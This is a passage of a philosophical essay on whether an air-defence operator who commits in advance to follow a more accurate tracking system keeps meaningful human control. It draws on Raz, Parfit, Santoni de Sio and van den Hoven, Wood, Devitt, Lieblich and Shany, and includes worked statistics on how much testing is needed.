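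The operator could face the same kind of choice. Suppose she has two tracking systems and knows that one is right on 99% of tracks and the other on 70%, but she can't tell which is which. Following either one gives an expected accuracy of 84.5%. She is right on 94% of tracks when she works alone, so if all mistakes are equally bad, she should do that. She knows that following one of the systems would be better, but she can't decide on that basis because she doesn't know which one.

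*Parfit on Moral Concepts* takes the miners case to show that Parfit in effect gave up the fact-relative sense. That seems too strong, because *The Philosophers' Magazine* quotes him as saying that we ought to use "wrong" in all these senses. A rescuer who later learns which shaft the miners were in will wish she had blocked it, and she needs the fact-relative sense to say why.

### Does legitimacy depend on the facts?

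The system passes Raz's normal test if the operator would follow her reasons better by obeying it than by judging for herself. This test looks fact-relative. Kirby (2017) points out in *The Service Conception* that Raz is a realist about reasons, so whether a would-be authority passes is generally a fact that doesn't depend on what the authority or its subjects believe. On this reading, the system could have gained its authority on the day it became more accurate than the operator, even if nobody noticed for a year.

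Kirby reports that, for Raz, consent generally can't justify an authority that fails the other conditions, though it may be decisive in marginal cases. So if the operator agrees to follow a system that makes worse decisions than she does, her agreement doesn't make the system legitimate.

Philosophers disagree more generally about whether what people ought to do depends on their perspective, meaning their beliefs, knowledge or evidence. Perspectivists think it does, and objectivists deny it. *The Intransparency of Political Legitimacy* (Brinkmann, 2023) adds to the objectivist case with an argument about governments. Brinkmann calls a value transparent if anyone with average mental capacities could feasibly find out whether something has it, and he argues that legitimacy is not transparent.

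His argument starts with a talented student of colour who drops out of an elite college after tutors and classmates subtly mistreat him. The dean sees only strict teaching and harmless banter, and the student himself may conclude that he lacked talent. People on the spot can therefore be unable to recognise an injustice. Because injustice can make an institution illegitimate, an institution can be illegitimate without their being able to know it.

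This applies fairly well to a system with a hidden fault. Suppose the tracking system tends to mark one small charter company's aircraft as hostile, and the trials included none of them. It seems right that the system shouldn't make the final decision about those aircraft, whether or not anyone could have discovered the fault. This shows that a hidden fault can destroy legitimacy, but it doesn't show that a system can gain legitimacy by being accurate when nobody has good evidence that it is.

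Brinkmann opens with a case that casts doubt on the view that facts alone can make a decision legitimate. A government conscripts Anthony to fight in a war that is just, but for reasons that only top politicians and diplomats know. Anthony looks hard for a justification and finds none. Brinkmann agrees that forcing him to fight is morally troubling, though he goes on to reject transparency as a general requirement. He also cites the philosopher Fabienne Peter, who objects that if legitimacy depends on facts alone, a decision might be legitimate while nobody is in a position to judge that it is.

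The philosopher Seth Lazar argues in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations* that the people who authorise a use of power must be able to determine whether those who hold it are using it legitimately and with proper authority. He imagines a state that pursues good ends but whose citizens can never find out whether it is following the rules they set for it. He thinks such a state could hardly be legitimate, partly because citizens can't hold officials to account for breaches they can't detect. The same reasoning would count against a defence ministry that bought an excellent tracking system but prevented parliament from checking how well the system worked or how the ministry was using it.

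Publishing the test results would help, but it wouldn't settle who was entitled to adopt the system. Stone and Mittelstadt (2025) warn in *Legitimate power, illegitimate automation* that writers on automated decisions often confuse legitimacy with public acceptance, or with other values such as accuracy and expertise. An accuracy of 98% is a reason to want the system, but it doesn't give anyone the right to impose it.

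### Mistaken orders

The choice between facts and evidence also affects whether a mistaken order is binding. Suppose the commander orders six hours of deference after reading a thorough test report. Nobody knows that the laboratory mixed up two sets of data and that the system is right on only 80% of tracks. Does the operator have to obey?

One view in legal philosophy is that an authority acting in good faith can give a binding order even if the order requires someone to do wrong. On this view she has to obey, because the commander acted in good faith. (The good faith has to be his, since a tracking system presumably doesn't have any.)

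On a rival view, an order binds only if the authority was permitted to give it, so whether this order binds her depends on the sense of "permitted". It does if the sense is evidence-relative, because the commander was permitted to give the order in that sense. He wasn't permitted in the fact-relative sense, so on that reading she never had an obligation to follow the system, although neither of them could have known that.

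Both results are uncomfortable. If permission depends on the facts, soldiers often can't tell which of their orders bind them. If it depends on the evidence, the operator can be obligated to fire at what turns out to be an airliner. The second result seems easier to accept, because she can at least act on it. But even if she owes it to her commander to fire, she may not be able to justify the shot to the people on board.

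### Raz's requirement that people can know

Raz revised parts of his account in his 2006 article on authority. In a passage that Kirby quotes, he argues that the point of being under an authority is to conform better to one's reasons. Except in special circumstances, someone can do this reliably only if she has reliable beliefs about who has legitimate authority and what that authority directs. If she can't have trustworthy beliefs about this, any belief she has is haphazard. Raz concludes that an authority's legitimacy must be knowable to its subjects, because "to exist authorities must be knowable".

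Raz's wording is stronger than the operator needs. Placani presents the requirement as a condition on when people are justified in following an authority's directives. Raz's sentence goes further and implies that an authority whose legitimacy nobody can know is not an authority.

The requirement applies in addition to the normal test. If a system isn't more accurate than the operator, she can't know that it is, however impressive its test results. So for Raz, neither the facts alone nor the evidence alone is enough.

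Kirby finds two parts to the requirement. The subject must actually believe that the authority meets the conditions for legitimacy, though it is enough that she would agree if asked. She must also be able to come to know that it does through an inquiry as thorough as the importance of the matter demands, but she need not have carried out that inquiry.

Suppose the operator trusts the system because of a sales brochure. A week of trials would have shown that the system is reliable, but nobody ran them. On Kirby's reading, she seems to meet the requirement because she could have acquired the knowledge, but she wouldn't meet it if the manufacturer had forbidden independent testing. Her reason for trusting the system is equally bad in both cases. For a decision about firing missiles, we should probably require that somebody has run the trials.

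Kirby also asks why belief should matter, since someone who obeys a good authority purely from fear of punishment might conform to her reasons just as reliably as someone who believes in it. He answers that Raz sees authority as a means for people to *judge* how to conform better. Raz compares following an authority with taking advice or being guided by technical devices, and says that people who do any of these remain ultimately self-reliant, because their own judgment leads them to recognise the authority.

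This may be the best support in Raz's work for the idea that an operator who follows a machine keeps some control. She decided that the machine was worth following, so her later acts depend on her own judgment. But that judgment can preserve her control only if it depends on what the machine is actually like.

Kirby doubts that Raz can always make authority depend on people's belief in it. Raz also defends governments that act on true beliefs about what is good for people, and Kirby thinks this defence works only if such governments can have authority over citizens who don't believe in that authority. The problem is smaller for pre-committed deference, since an operator who knowingly agrees to follow a system because it outperforms her already believes in it.

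### Four operators

Suppose each of four operators sincerely believes that her system is more accurate than she is and agrees to follow it for six hours. "Good evidence" means that the system did well in careful trials, and "poor evidence" means that the operator has only read a brochure.

| System | Evidence | Do the facts justify following it? | Does the evidence justify following it? | Could it have authority under Raz's 2006 requirement? |
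|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | Good | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reliable | Poor | Yes | No | Only if a suitable inquiry would have confirmed it |
| Unreliable | Good | No | Yes | No |
| Unreliable | Poor | No | No | No |

All four act rightly relative to their beliefs, so the belief-relative standard doesn't help us choose between them. It is mainly useful for judging blame. *Parfit on Moral Concepts* explains that Parfit connects blame primarily with what people believed. We can criticise the operators who relied on a brochure, even in terms of their own beliefs, if they knew that a brochure is weak evidence and agreed anyway. Otherwise, the standard seems too kind to them. Parfit favours a Kantian view of blame, which leaves no room for luck. On this view, the operator whose system turns out to be reliable is no less to blame than the one whose system shoots down an airliner.

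The operator with the reliable but untested system got lucky. Nothing went wrong on her shift, and the passengers flying past were as safe as they would have been if she had run a thousand trials, so it may seem odd to call this a failure of control.

The problem is that the operator would have agreed just as readily to follow a bad system. Suppose ten models are on sale with similar brochures, and four are right on 98% of tracks and six on 80%. If she picks one at random and follows it, her expected accuracy is 87.2%, well below the 94% she would manage alone. Suppose instead that she first tests the model on 100 tracks, follows it only if it makes at most five mistakes, and otherwise works alone. Her expected accuracy rises to about 95.6%, because a 98% model nearly always passes this test and an 80% model almost never does.

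If both operators happen to pick the same good model, they fire the same shots. If the model had been bad, the operator who ran the test would have refused to follow it, while the other would have fired at the targets it marked. Control seems to require this kind of sensitivity to whether the model is good. A driver who falls asleep on a straight road isn't controlling the car, even if it stays in its lane until she wakes up.

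An objectivist might reply that passengers care whether the system works, not whether anyone has evidence that it does. This is true, and on any given day they would be safer with a good untested system than with a bad one that had passed its trials. But nobody can choose systems in advance by whether they actually work. People can choose a rule for adopting systems, and a rule that requires testing would protect passengers better than one that accepts manufacturers' claims.

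Good evidence of reliability isn't enough for control either. Suppose an operator's system passed its trials, but a fault that the trials could not have revealed makes it wrong on a third of real tracks. She acted reasonably, and we shouldn't blame her. But although she has good reason to think she is in control, she has no more control than a driver whose brakes fail the day after an inspection.

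So the evidence-relative standard is the right one for judging whether an operator acted reasonably, but control requires more. The system has to be reliable, and people have to rely on it because they have evidence that it is. (This can't mean that it never errs. If every false mark from a reliable system meant a loss of control, nobody who depends on an instrument would ever have any.)

### Whose evidence counts, and when

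The evidence that bears on an agreement is usually divided among several people, so "the available evidence" is ambiguous. The Philosophers' Magazine distinguishes between asking whether an act would be wrong given all the evidence available, given the evidence available to the person acting, and given what *we* know even if she doesn't.

Suppose at noon the operator agrees to follow the system because she has read a one-page summary of its trials. Her commander has the full report, which mentions poor results in heavy rain. At one o'clock the developer learns from another customer that the current version sometimes mistakes a common airliner for a bomber. At two o'clock it is raining hard, and the system marks an object as hostile. The operator's evidence still supports firing, but the commander's supports suspending the agreement until the rain stops, and the developer's supports suspending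 it regardless of the weather.

We should judge whether to criticise the operator by the evidence she had and any she could easily have asked for, since she couldn't act on a warning that nobody sent her. But her evidence would be a poor measure of human control. The less the developer and the commander told her, the better justified her deference would look, and a manufacturer could strengthen the case for following its system by withholding unfavourable reports.

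The operator wouldn't treat her own evidence as decisive either. If she rings the developer to ask whether she ought to keep following the system, she wants to know what the developer knows. She could work out which answer her own evidence supports without ringing anybody.

Pooling everyone's evidence is also unsatisfactory, because an engineer's knowledge contributes nothing to control until he passes it on. It seems to matter only if it reaches someone who can suspend the agreement in time. In the example, the operator acts reasonably at two o'clock, but the people responsible for the system have lost a good deal of control over it, because the engineer who knows about the fault hasn't told anyone who could stop the firing.

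The evidence the operator has at noon can justify agreeing to follow the system, but whether she should still follow it at two o'clock depends on the evidence she has by then, which may include what she has learned during the shift. Suppose that at noon she thinks there is a 95% chance that the system is right on 98% of tracks and a 5% chance that it has a fault and is right on only 70%. Its expected accuracy is 96.6%, so she is right to agree. She then learns from radio contact that the system got three of the next 20 tracks wrong. A faulty system is about 11 times as likely as a sound one to make exactly three mistakes in 20, so the probability of a fault rises from 5% to about 37%. The system's expected accuracy falls to about 88%, and she should go back to judging for herself.

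Two mistakes in 20 wouldn't have been enough to change her decision. Most people couldn't work that out during a shift, so it would help to decide beforehand how many mistakes would be enough.

### What a test can establish

A 98% success rate means little without the number of trials behind it. If the system made 20 mistakes in 1,000 independent, representative trials, the 95% upper bound on its error rate is about 2.9%, comfortably below the operator's 6%. If it made one mistake in 50 trials, it still has a 98% success rate, but the upper bound is about 9.1%. The second result doesn't rule out that the system is worse than she is. (Her own 94% needs the same scrutiny.)

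The calculation is simplest when the system makes no mistakes at all. If its true error rate is *p*, the probability of *n* independent trials without a mistake is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. To show that the error rate is below 0.1%, the developer therefore needs about 3,000 trials without a mistake. One mistake raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so she would then need about 4,700 trials.

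How much testing is enough depends on what the operator needs to know. Just 49 trials without a mistake would be good evidence that the system's error rate is below her own 6%. But if wrongful shots are very bad, being better than the operator may not be good enough, and showing that the error rate is below 0.1% would take about 60 times as many trials.

The 95% means only that a system with a true error rate of 0.1% would get through 3,000 trials without a mistake about 5% of the time. A developer who tries 20 versions with that error rate can expect one of them to pass by luck. If she reports only that version, its 3,000 perfect trials are much weaker evidence than they appear.

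A bound on the average error rate can also hide a much higher rate for the objects that matter most. If one track in 100 is an airliner, 3,000 trials contain about 30 airliners. If the system gets all 30 right, that shows only that its error rate for airliners is below about 10%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 airliners, which means about 300,000 tracks unless the developer deliberately included more airliners.

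Trials also have to be independent. If the developer gets her 3,000 tracks by flying the same 30 aircraft past the same radar 100 times each, in the same weather, she may learn little more than she would from 30 tracks. A mistake on one type of aircraft is likely to show up in all of that type's flights or in none.

All this makes it hard to say what the operator ought to do given only the test record. The Philosophers' Magazine illustrates a general difficulty of this kind with a promise. We might say that someone ought to do something given only that she promised to, but whether the promise binds her depends on further facts, such as whether anyone forced her to make it. Similarly, 3,000 perfect trials can justify the operator's agreement only if, for example, the trials resembled her shift and the developer reported all of them, so she needs evidence about the trials as well as their results.

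She also doesn't necessarily need an explanation of how the system works, though one would help her guess where it might fail. Lazar describes how developers of machine-learning systems adjust a model until it performs well on a benchmark, without knowing why it works. A good record can show that such a system is reliable under the test conditions. But without some understanding of what the system responds to, it is hard to tell which other conditions are similar enough for that record to apply.

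An update weakens the evidence because the trials were of the old version. Suppose the old version had an error rate of 0.1%, and one update in 50 introduces a fault that raises it to 10%. The expected error rate after an update is then about 0.3%, three times the old rate. Running 30 new trials takes little effort and would expose a fault of that size about 96% of the time. But the trials would probably miss a rise from 0.1% to 0.5%, because the new version would make no mistakes in 30 trials about 86% of the time.

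A new setting can weaken the evidence more. Suppose all 3,000 trials took place over open sea, and the operator's battery then moves to a city where 10% of tracks are helicopters and light aircraft that never appeared in the trials. The bound of 0.1% still covers the other 90% of tracks if the system handles them the same way over land, but the trials provide no bound for the new 10%. The system could get every one of those wrong, which would make its overall error rate about 10%, worse than the operator's. More trials over the sea wouldn't lower that worst case. Someone has to test the system on helicopters and light aircraft, or the agreement has to exclude them.

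## Can a decision made beforehand count as control at the moment of action?

Suppose the trials were sound, the system hasn't changed since, and the operator had good reason at noon to agree to follow it. At two o'clock the system marks an object as hostile and she fires. Any thinking that led to the shot took place at noon, before the object appeared on anyone's screen.

The delay alone doesn't seem to rule out control. Someone who sets an alarm clock controls when she wakes up, although she is asleep when it rings. But she knows what the clock will do and when. The operator knew at noon only that she would fire at objects the system would pick.

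### Tracking and tracing

One influential theory of meaningful human control leaves room for control from a distance. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed it in 2018. As Wood (2026) presents it, they build on the idea that people control an action when it comes from a mechanism that is their own and that responds to reasons. They set two conditions:

- *Tracking*: the system must demonstrably respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances.
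- *Tracing*: what the system does must be traceable to at least one person with a proper moral understanding.

"Moral reasons" is broad here and includes plain facts, such as the fact that an object is a tank.

The operator's arrangement appears to meet both conditions. Many of the reasons that matter in air defence concern which objects threaten people, and the system judges this more accurately than she does. Her shots can be traced to the commander, who read the trial report, and to her, because she knew the system's record and accepted the order. Neither condition requires anyone to be thinking about the target when she fires.

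The arrangement meets the tracking and tracing conditions partly because they apply to the people and machines together. If the commander sent the operator home and wired the system to the launcher, the system would still respond to the same reasons, and its shots could still be traced to him. So if meeting these conditions makes the operator's deference a form of control, the wired system also seems to be under human control.

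Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven wouldn't accept this. According to Wood, they think autonomous weapons fail the tracking condition because they can't follow the reasoning that international law requires or adjust flexibly to the morally relevant features of their surroundings. If the wired system fails for these reasons, adding an operator who passes on every mark unexamined doesn't fix it, because she has agreed not to do either of these things, even though she could.

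Whether the operator adds anything to tracking therefore depends on what she still responds to. Suppose the airport phones to say that an airliner has lost its transponder and is off course, and the system has no access to the call. If her agreement makes an exception for such calls, she and the system together respond to this reason. If it doesn't, the call has no effect. Deferring can improve tracking over the whole shift but still make the arrangement unresponsive to a few reasons that a person working alone would have noticed.

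Tracing has a similar weakness. The commander understands what the system is for, how often it errs and what harm an error would do, but he knows nothing about the object that appears at two o'clock. An artillery crew that fires at coordinates received by radio knows just as little about its target, but normally an officer higher up has looked at that target and chosen it, which nobody has done for the operator's object.

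### When more than one answer is reasonable

Tracking is also harder to apply when the relevant reasons don't favour one option. For example, an air-defence crew may see an unidentified aircraft approaching a town. If the crew fires now, the wreckage will fall on open fields. If it waits a minute, it may learn that the aircraft is friendly, but if the aircraft is hostile, shooting it down then will drop wreckage on houses. Two experienced commanders who agree on all the facts and probabilities could choose differently without either making a mistake.

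A system that fires now and one that waits both respond to the relevant reasons, so we can't use tracking to determine whether people control which of the two happens. Whether the system fires or waits may depend on a threshold that an engineer picked for convenience, such as marking objects as hostile at 90% confidence instead of 95%. If we trace the shot back, we may find nobody who understood that this threshold would determine whether aircrew or townspeople were put at risk.

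The system's better record also gives the operator no reason to defer in such a case, because neither answer is wrong. The commander could make the choice himself at noon by ordering the battery to wait whenever the two risks are close. This would be a good example of advance control, because he would be deciding the same question that comes up later. But he can do this only for the kinds of case he thinks of beforehand.

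### Limits that people set beforehand

Wood thinks the tracking condition is too strict. He imagines a thermostat that senses how warm he feels and adjusts the office so that it always feels like 72°F to him. He wears a thick sweater on the day a colleague with a medical condition visits, so the thermostat cools the room and the colleague suffers. The thermostat didn't track Wood's moral reason to keep the room warm. Wood says it was still under his control, even if he could change the settings only early in the morning, and that he was at fault for forgetting about his colleague.

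That seems right about the thermostat. But people who ask for control over weapons usually want more than control over a device. Wood says that if he fired a gun blindly into the air, he would have meaningful human control over the gun, though not over where each bullet lands, and would be using that control criminally. If meaningful human control is this easy to have, requiring it does little to protect bystanders.

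Wood's own proposal also requires people to understand a weapon well enough to reasonably foresee what it will do, and to know how to limit it. They can give it a short range, have it switch itself off after an hour, or send it only to places where it is unlikely to go wrong. For example, an anti-tank weapon that uses radar, sound and ground vibration might reliably tell tanks from cars but not from bulldozers. Its users could keep it away from building sites and farmland, or launch it at night when farmers are asleep. They could also require matching readings from several sensors before it attacks. Wood borrows Sean Welsh's distinction between the "policy loop", in which people set the rules for a weapon, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out. Wood thinks control depends on the policy loop. He argues that if people had to control each attack directly, many existing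 anti-missile defences would be impermissible.

This is a strong case for the view that people can control an attack through decisions they make beforehand. It might seem to cover the operator, whose commander could limit her agreement to certain hours, sectors and kinds of aircraft. But Wood also distinguishes systems that extend a person's will from systems onto which people offload their will. If someone wants to destroy every armoured vehicle in grid square D-14 and sends a weapon that can do it, the weapon extends her will. His main example of offloading is decision support. He thinks that a person who simply defers to a machine's recommendations stops acting as an agent, even if she makes every final decision to strike, and he compares such people to "meat-robots pressing buttons". (He adds that not all decision-support systems have this effect, and that design and training make a difference.)

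So Wood seems to accept the wired system and reject the operator, although they produce the same shots under the same limits. He considers the similar objection that an officer who sets the parameters of a decision-support system is doing the same thing as someone who launches an autonomous weapon. He answers that whoever launches the weapon has to think through the targets, the bystanders and the limits in advance, whereas a person using decision support starts thinking only after the machine's recommendation has framed the question for her.

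This answer doesn't apply to pre-committed deference, because there the thinking comes first. By Wood's reasoning, the system extends the will of whoever considered the targets, bystanders and limits at noon. If the commander did all of this and the operator merely accepted the result, the system extends his will, and she is close to being the cog Wood describes. If she helped to plan the shift, it extends hers too. In both cases, whatever control they have comes from the planning, and her pressing the button adds to it only if in some circumstances she wouldn't press it.

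It also matters what the person agreed to. On Wood's view, a person who wants every armoured vehicle in D-14 destroyed can have control without knowing which vehicles the weapon will find. But she can say what she wants without mentioning the weapon, so if it hits a bulldozer, it has done something she didn't want. By contrast, if an operator agrees to fire at *whatever the system marks* and it marks an airliner, firing at the airliner is what she agreed to do. If she had instead agreed to fire at incoming missiles and hostile aircraft, using the marks to find them, she would fire the same shots on most days, but firing at the airliner would be a failure of the plan. Only this second agreement gives the system an aim of hers to extend, because the first doesn't specify any targets until the system marks them.

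### Directives written in advance

The philosopher and cognitive scientist Kate Devitt proposes a more formal version of advance control in *Meaningful Human Command* (2023). She starts from three situations in which watching a system as it works does little good. The system may act faster than anyone can follow, as in cyber defence. It may act so slowly that people stop paying attention, as with an uncrewed vessel on a long undersea patrol. Or there may be too many machines to watch at once. In these situations, she suggests, the people responsible should think carefully beforehand and record the result in an "advance control directive".

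Devitt's model is the advance care directive in medicine, in which people state what treatment they want if they later become unable to decide. Before writing the military version, commanders would work with the system during development, exercises and trials. Simulations would slow down fast systems and speed up slow ones so that people could go through the system's decisions at a human pace. Devitt leaves open whether autonomous systems will be predictable enough for this. She focuses on how people can remain responsible for a system and doesn't try to settle what meaningful human control is.

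The medical comparison fits a commander who writes rules for a machine better than it fits the operator. A patient who writes "no ventilator" knows what she is refusing, and other people later follow *her* instructions. The operator promises to follow instructions that the system has not yet produced. The closest medical equivalent would be a patient who writes "give me whatever treatment the computer recommends". She has made a real and possibly sensible choice, but she has less control over her treatment than the patient who refused the ventilator.

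The patient decides in advance because she may be unconscious when the decision comes up, whereas the operator will be awake. The operator's agreement to defer for six hours applies whether she has seconds or minutes to decide. If a missile leaves her five seconds, she may be no more able to deliberate than if she were unconscious, and Devitt notes that training can speed up gut reactions but not careful reasoning. But if a slow aircraft will take ten minutes to reach the city, she has time to think, and the comparison with the patient gives her no reason to rely on what she decided at noon.

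### Is there a duty to reconsider?

Opponents of autonomous weapons sometimes argue that a person should always take a last look before a weapon kills. MacIntosh (2021), in *Fire and Forget*, attributes this view to the lawyer Mary Ellen O'Connell and compares the moment to the final telephone call to a governor before an execution. He separates three questions: whether anyone should reopen the decision at that point, whether they should reverse it, and whether a person or a machine should be the one to reconsider. He denies that there is a general duty to reopen it, and gives several kinds of case:

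- A planner may expect to think most clearly at launch, and to face confusion and temptation later.
- An attack may be horrible in the short term but save more lives in the long term, so that someone who reconsidered at the last minute would wrongly call it off.
- A threat may deter an enemy only if the enemy believes that nobody will reconsider.
- Some weapons can't be called back. Nobody can stop a bullet at the skin, and a radio link for recalling a drone could let the enemy take it over.
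- Several drone operators might attack together, like a firing squad, so that none of them knows who killed the target. If each could find out and withdraw, each might leave it to the others.

MacIntosh thinks the commander should reconsider after launch if she learns that many more people will die than she had predicted. But if she knew from the start that she would feel compassion later, he thinks feeling it is no reason to call off the attack. He also discusses the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's suggestion that someone about to kill might find any death more horrible than they had thought, and so learn something about morality. He replies that people are unlikely to learn anything like this from some attacks, and that they can also learn by studying an attack afterwards.

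The strength of this argument depends on how good people are at reconsidering. Suppose a commander launches slow missiles at supply depots, and in 2% of these missions civilians arrive after the launch. A strike on civilians counts as 10 units of harm and an abandoned sound mission as 1. If she never reconsiders, the expected harm is 0.2 units per mission. Now suppose she takes a last look, notices the civilians 90% of the time, and mistakenly abandons 10% of the sound missions. The expected harm falls to about 0.12 units (0.02 from civilians she doesn't notice and about 0.1 from abandoned missions). Looking would do more harm than good only if she abandoned more than about 18% of her sound missions. MacIntosh could accept this, since his agent aims for the best expected results, but it means his cases don't show that anyone should *usually* let a weapon run without looking again.

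The operator's case is closest to that of the planner who thinks most clearly beforehand. At noon the operator has the trial report in front of her and nobody is attacking, so she can compare herself with the system more calmly than she could at two o'clock. If an odd-looking track later tempts her to wonder whether she is the better judge, she has good reason to resist. But at noon she knew nothing about this particular object. MacIntosh's planner chose an action and then let the weapon carry it out, whereas the operator chose only how the action would be selected. If she learns a relevant fact about the object that she couldn't have known at noon, MacIntosh's argument gives her no reason to disregard it.

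His argument also offers little reason to keep her in the control room. He observes that some people in the loop already have such algorithmic roles that they can't really decide anything, and suggests that a machine should take over to spare their consciences. He wants "meaningful moral control", by which he means that the right thing happens, and he would prefer a good robot to a bad human. Many people would too, but if nobody directed the robot, its good behaviour wouldn't be an example of *human* control.

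### Discretion up to the last moment

The most direct objection to deciding beforehand comes from administrative law, which governs how officials use their powers. Lieblich and Benvenisti (2016), in *The obligation to exercise discretion in warfare*, were dissatisfied with the debate over autonomous weapons, in which one side appealed to good results and the other held that such weapons would be wrong even if they complied with the law. They proposed treating war as a kind of government. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Obligation to Exercise Discretion*, Lieblich (2016) argued to diplomats in Geneva that advanced armies now often fight armed groups in failing states, where nobody else can protect civilians. In his view, the attacker decides those civilians' fate much as a government does for its citizens, so it should observe some of the same legal standards.

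One of these standards forbids officials to fetter their discretion, that is, to bind themselves in advance to decide all cases in a certain way. Lieblich connects this with the duty in the laws of war to take "constant care" to spare civilians, which he thinks requires commanders and their subordinates to exercise discretion until the moment they pull the trigger. An autonomous weapon can't exercise such discretion as long as it lacks anything like human reflection on its own thinking. Its programming binds the decision beforehand, and Lieblich considers decisions made this way inherently arbitrary.

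He expects the reply that people exercised discretion earlier, when they programmed or deployed the weapon. He thinks this concedes the point, because the duty is to exercise discretion in real time. He also argues that if the commander who deploys the weapon can't predict how it will operate, she hasn't really made its decisions in advance. If she can foresee exactly what it will do, the weapon is too simple to meet the complex standards of the laws of war. Having the weapon freeze when a situation becomes too complex wouldn't help, because recognising complexity itself takes discretion.

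The dilemma seems to overlook a kind of foresight that is compatible with a sophisticated system. Someone can know that a calculator will multiply two large numbers correctly without knowing what the answer will be. Similarly, the operator's commander can have good evidence that the system will usually distinguish missiles from airliners without being able to predict how it will mark any one object. But this evidence doesn't give him a view about the particular object, and Lieblich could reply that the duty requires one.

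On this view, the operator, unlike the machine, can exercise discretion at two o'clock, but she has promised not to. If fettering discretion makes a decision arbitrary, then her decision is arbitrary too.

Lieblich gives two reasons for the ban on fettering. One is that people make better decisions in a complicated world if they can keep adjusting them. He says he means better in the long run, so a few good results without discretion wouldn't refute him. But the operator also defers to the machine to get better decisions in the long run, so this reason supports her agreement, at least until conditions change.

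The other reason is that officials owe each person the respect of considering her case. Better accuracy can't satisfy this duty, because a passenger on a misidentified airliner could still complain that nobody thought about her flight at all. But cancelling the agreement might not help her much. An operator with three seconds to look at a symbol on a screen can hardly give the passenger's case the consideration that Lieblich has in mind.

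Administrative law also permits some advance decisions, despite its ban on fettering discretion. In *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology*, a British case that Lieblich cites in support of the ban, the House of Lords allowed a ministry to follow a fixed policy provided it was willing to listen to anyone with something new to say. By that standard, the operator may follow the system as a general policy but may not ignore the call about the airliner.

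### What orders are for

Another reply to Lieblich and Benvenisti is that they misunderstand what an order is. Orders give exclusionary reasons in Raz's sense, so a soldier whose officer tells him to hold a bridge needn't work out for himself whether holding it is wise. Criminal law partly reflects this, because a soldier who commits a crime while obeying an order may have a defence of superior orders, even if the commander used his discretion badly. He has to disobey only when an order is *manifestly* unlawful, and he doesn't need the methods of administrative law to recognise such an order.

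An Israeli court gave the best-known description of such orders. In 1956, border police at Kafr Qasim shot dead dozens of Arab villagers who were returning from work after the start of a curfew they hadn't heard about. The officers' commander had told them beforehand to shoot anyone they found outside. The court held that the order was manifestly unlawful, and said that a black flag flies over such an order and its illegality pierces the eye.

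If this reply is right, Lieblich and Benvenisti can't distinguish soldiers from machines by the discretion soldiers have, because a good order removes most of it. The difference is supposed to be emotion instead. Lawyers now vet many military orders in advance, so an order may already have passed every legal test when a soldier receives it. Unlike a machine, the soldier can still be appalled by the order and refuse it.

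The reply shows that it is normal for an operator to fire because of an order she accepted at noon, but it doesn't show that she has control. An order that relieves her of the decision does so because somebody else is making it. An officer who orders an attack on a particular bunker has thought about that bunker. Here, the commander has thought about the system and the shift but not about the object, so the order removes the operator's discretion over the object without passing it to another person.

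The exception for manifestly unlawful orders also protects her less than it protects other soldiers. The policemen at Kafr Qasim could see that they were aiming at villagers, but the operator may be unable to tell an airliner from a bomber on her screen. Grimal and Pollard, in *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders*, raise the possibility that a future machine might itself refuse manifestly unlawful orders. That could prevent some terrible mistakes, but the machine would be exercising the check, not the operator.

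### The freedom to hold fire

Others want the person who fires to do more than refuse in extreme cases. Devitt opens her chapter with a passage by the philosopher Peter Asaro, who requires that the person who verifies targets and starts an attack have enough time to deliberate, suitable training and good information, and be accountable. Devitt hopes to meet such demands in advance, and the training and deliberation could clearly happen before the shift. But Asaro's requirements are for someone who verifies targets, which the operator has agreed not to do.

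Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, also quote Asaro's claim that "justice itself cannot be delegated to automated processes". They find this kind of argument incomplete because it doesn't make clear how people's decision to program a weapon to attack only legitimate targets differs morally from a soldier's decision on the battlefield. So they look for something a soldier can do that the weapon can't, even if the weapon follows the law perfectly.

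Shany and Shereshevsky argue that a soldier can decide not to use force that the law allows. The laws of war permit attacks on enemy soldiers but don't require them. They cite George Orwell's memoir of the Spanish Civil War, in which he had a chance to shoot an enemy who was running along a trench holding up his trousers. Orwell didn't shoot, partly because the man no longer looked to him like a "Fascist". An autonomous weapon that attacked every lawful target would have fired. Shany and Shereshevsky care more about the choice itself than the compassion behind it. As long as a person decides, the outcome remains open until the end, and the people under attack can hope that someone will spare them, if only on a whim.

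They admit that a large enough improvement in protecting people could outweigh this. Their argument would also be weaker against a machine that sometimes held its fire as people do, although programmers would have written that restraint in advance.

Wood judges the operator in nearly the opposite way to Shany and Shereshevsky. He is concerned with whose will set the attack in motion, so he can accept the wired system, because people planned its use, but he worries about a person who defers to the machine. Shany and Shereshevsky are concerned with whether a person could still stop the attack. They object to the wired system, but they see an important difference between autonomous weapons and systems that support a human decision.

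The operator has promised to fire, but people can break promises, so having a human soldier there leaves open the possibility that she won't pull the trigger. This is an awkward defence of pre-committed deference, because it would mean that she preserves human control to the extent that she might not keep her agreement. The commander wants her to keep it every time, and if she does, the pilot on her screen has no more chance of being spared than if he were facing a machine.

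An operator would need to see something that might move her to mercy. Orwell held fire partly because he saw that the enemy soldier was holding up his trousers as he ran, but a radar track shows no such detail. The value of being free to hold fire also depends on the target. If the target is an uncrewed missile heading for a hospital, nobody is on board to spare, and holding fire would be disastrous for the patients. The argument for keeping that freedom is much stronger when the target is a crewed aircraft that has turned for home.

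Part of the difficulty goes away if the operator defers to the system on fewer questions. She could agree to accept its marks on whether an object is hostile and leave open whether to fire. At two o'clock she would take it as settled that the aircraft is hostile, notice that it is leaving, and let it go. She would give up a little of what she wanted from the agreement, because she would have to look beyond the mark and decide whether to fire, but she wouldn't have to redo the identification.

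### Changing one thing at a time

The operator decides early, decides without knowing the target, and gives up the freedom to refuse. We can change these features separately to see which ones the arguments depend on.

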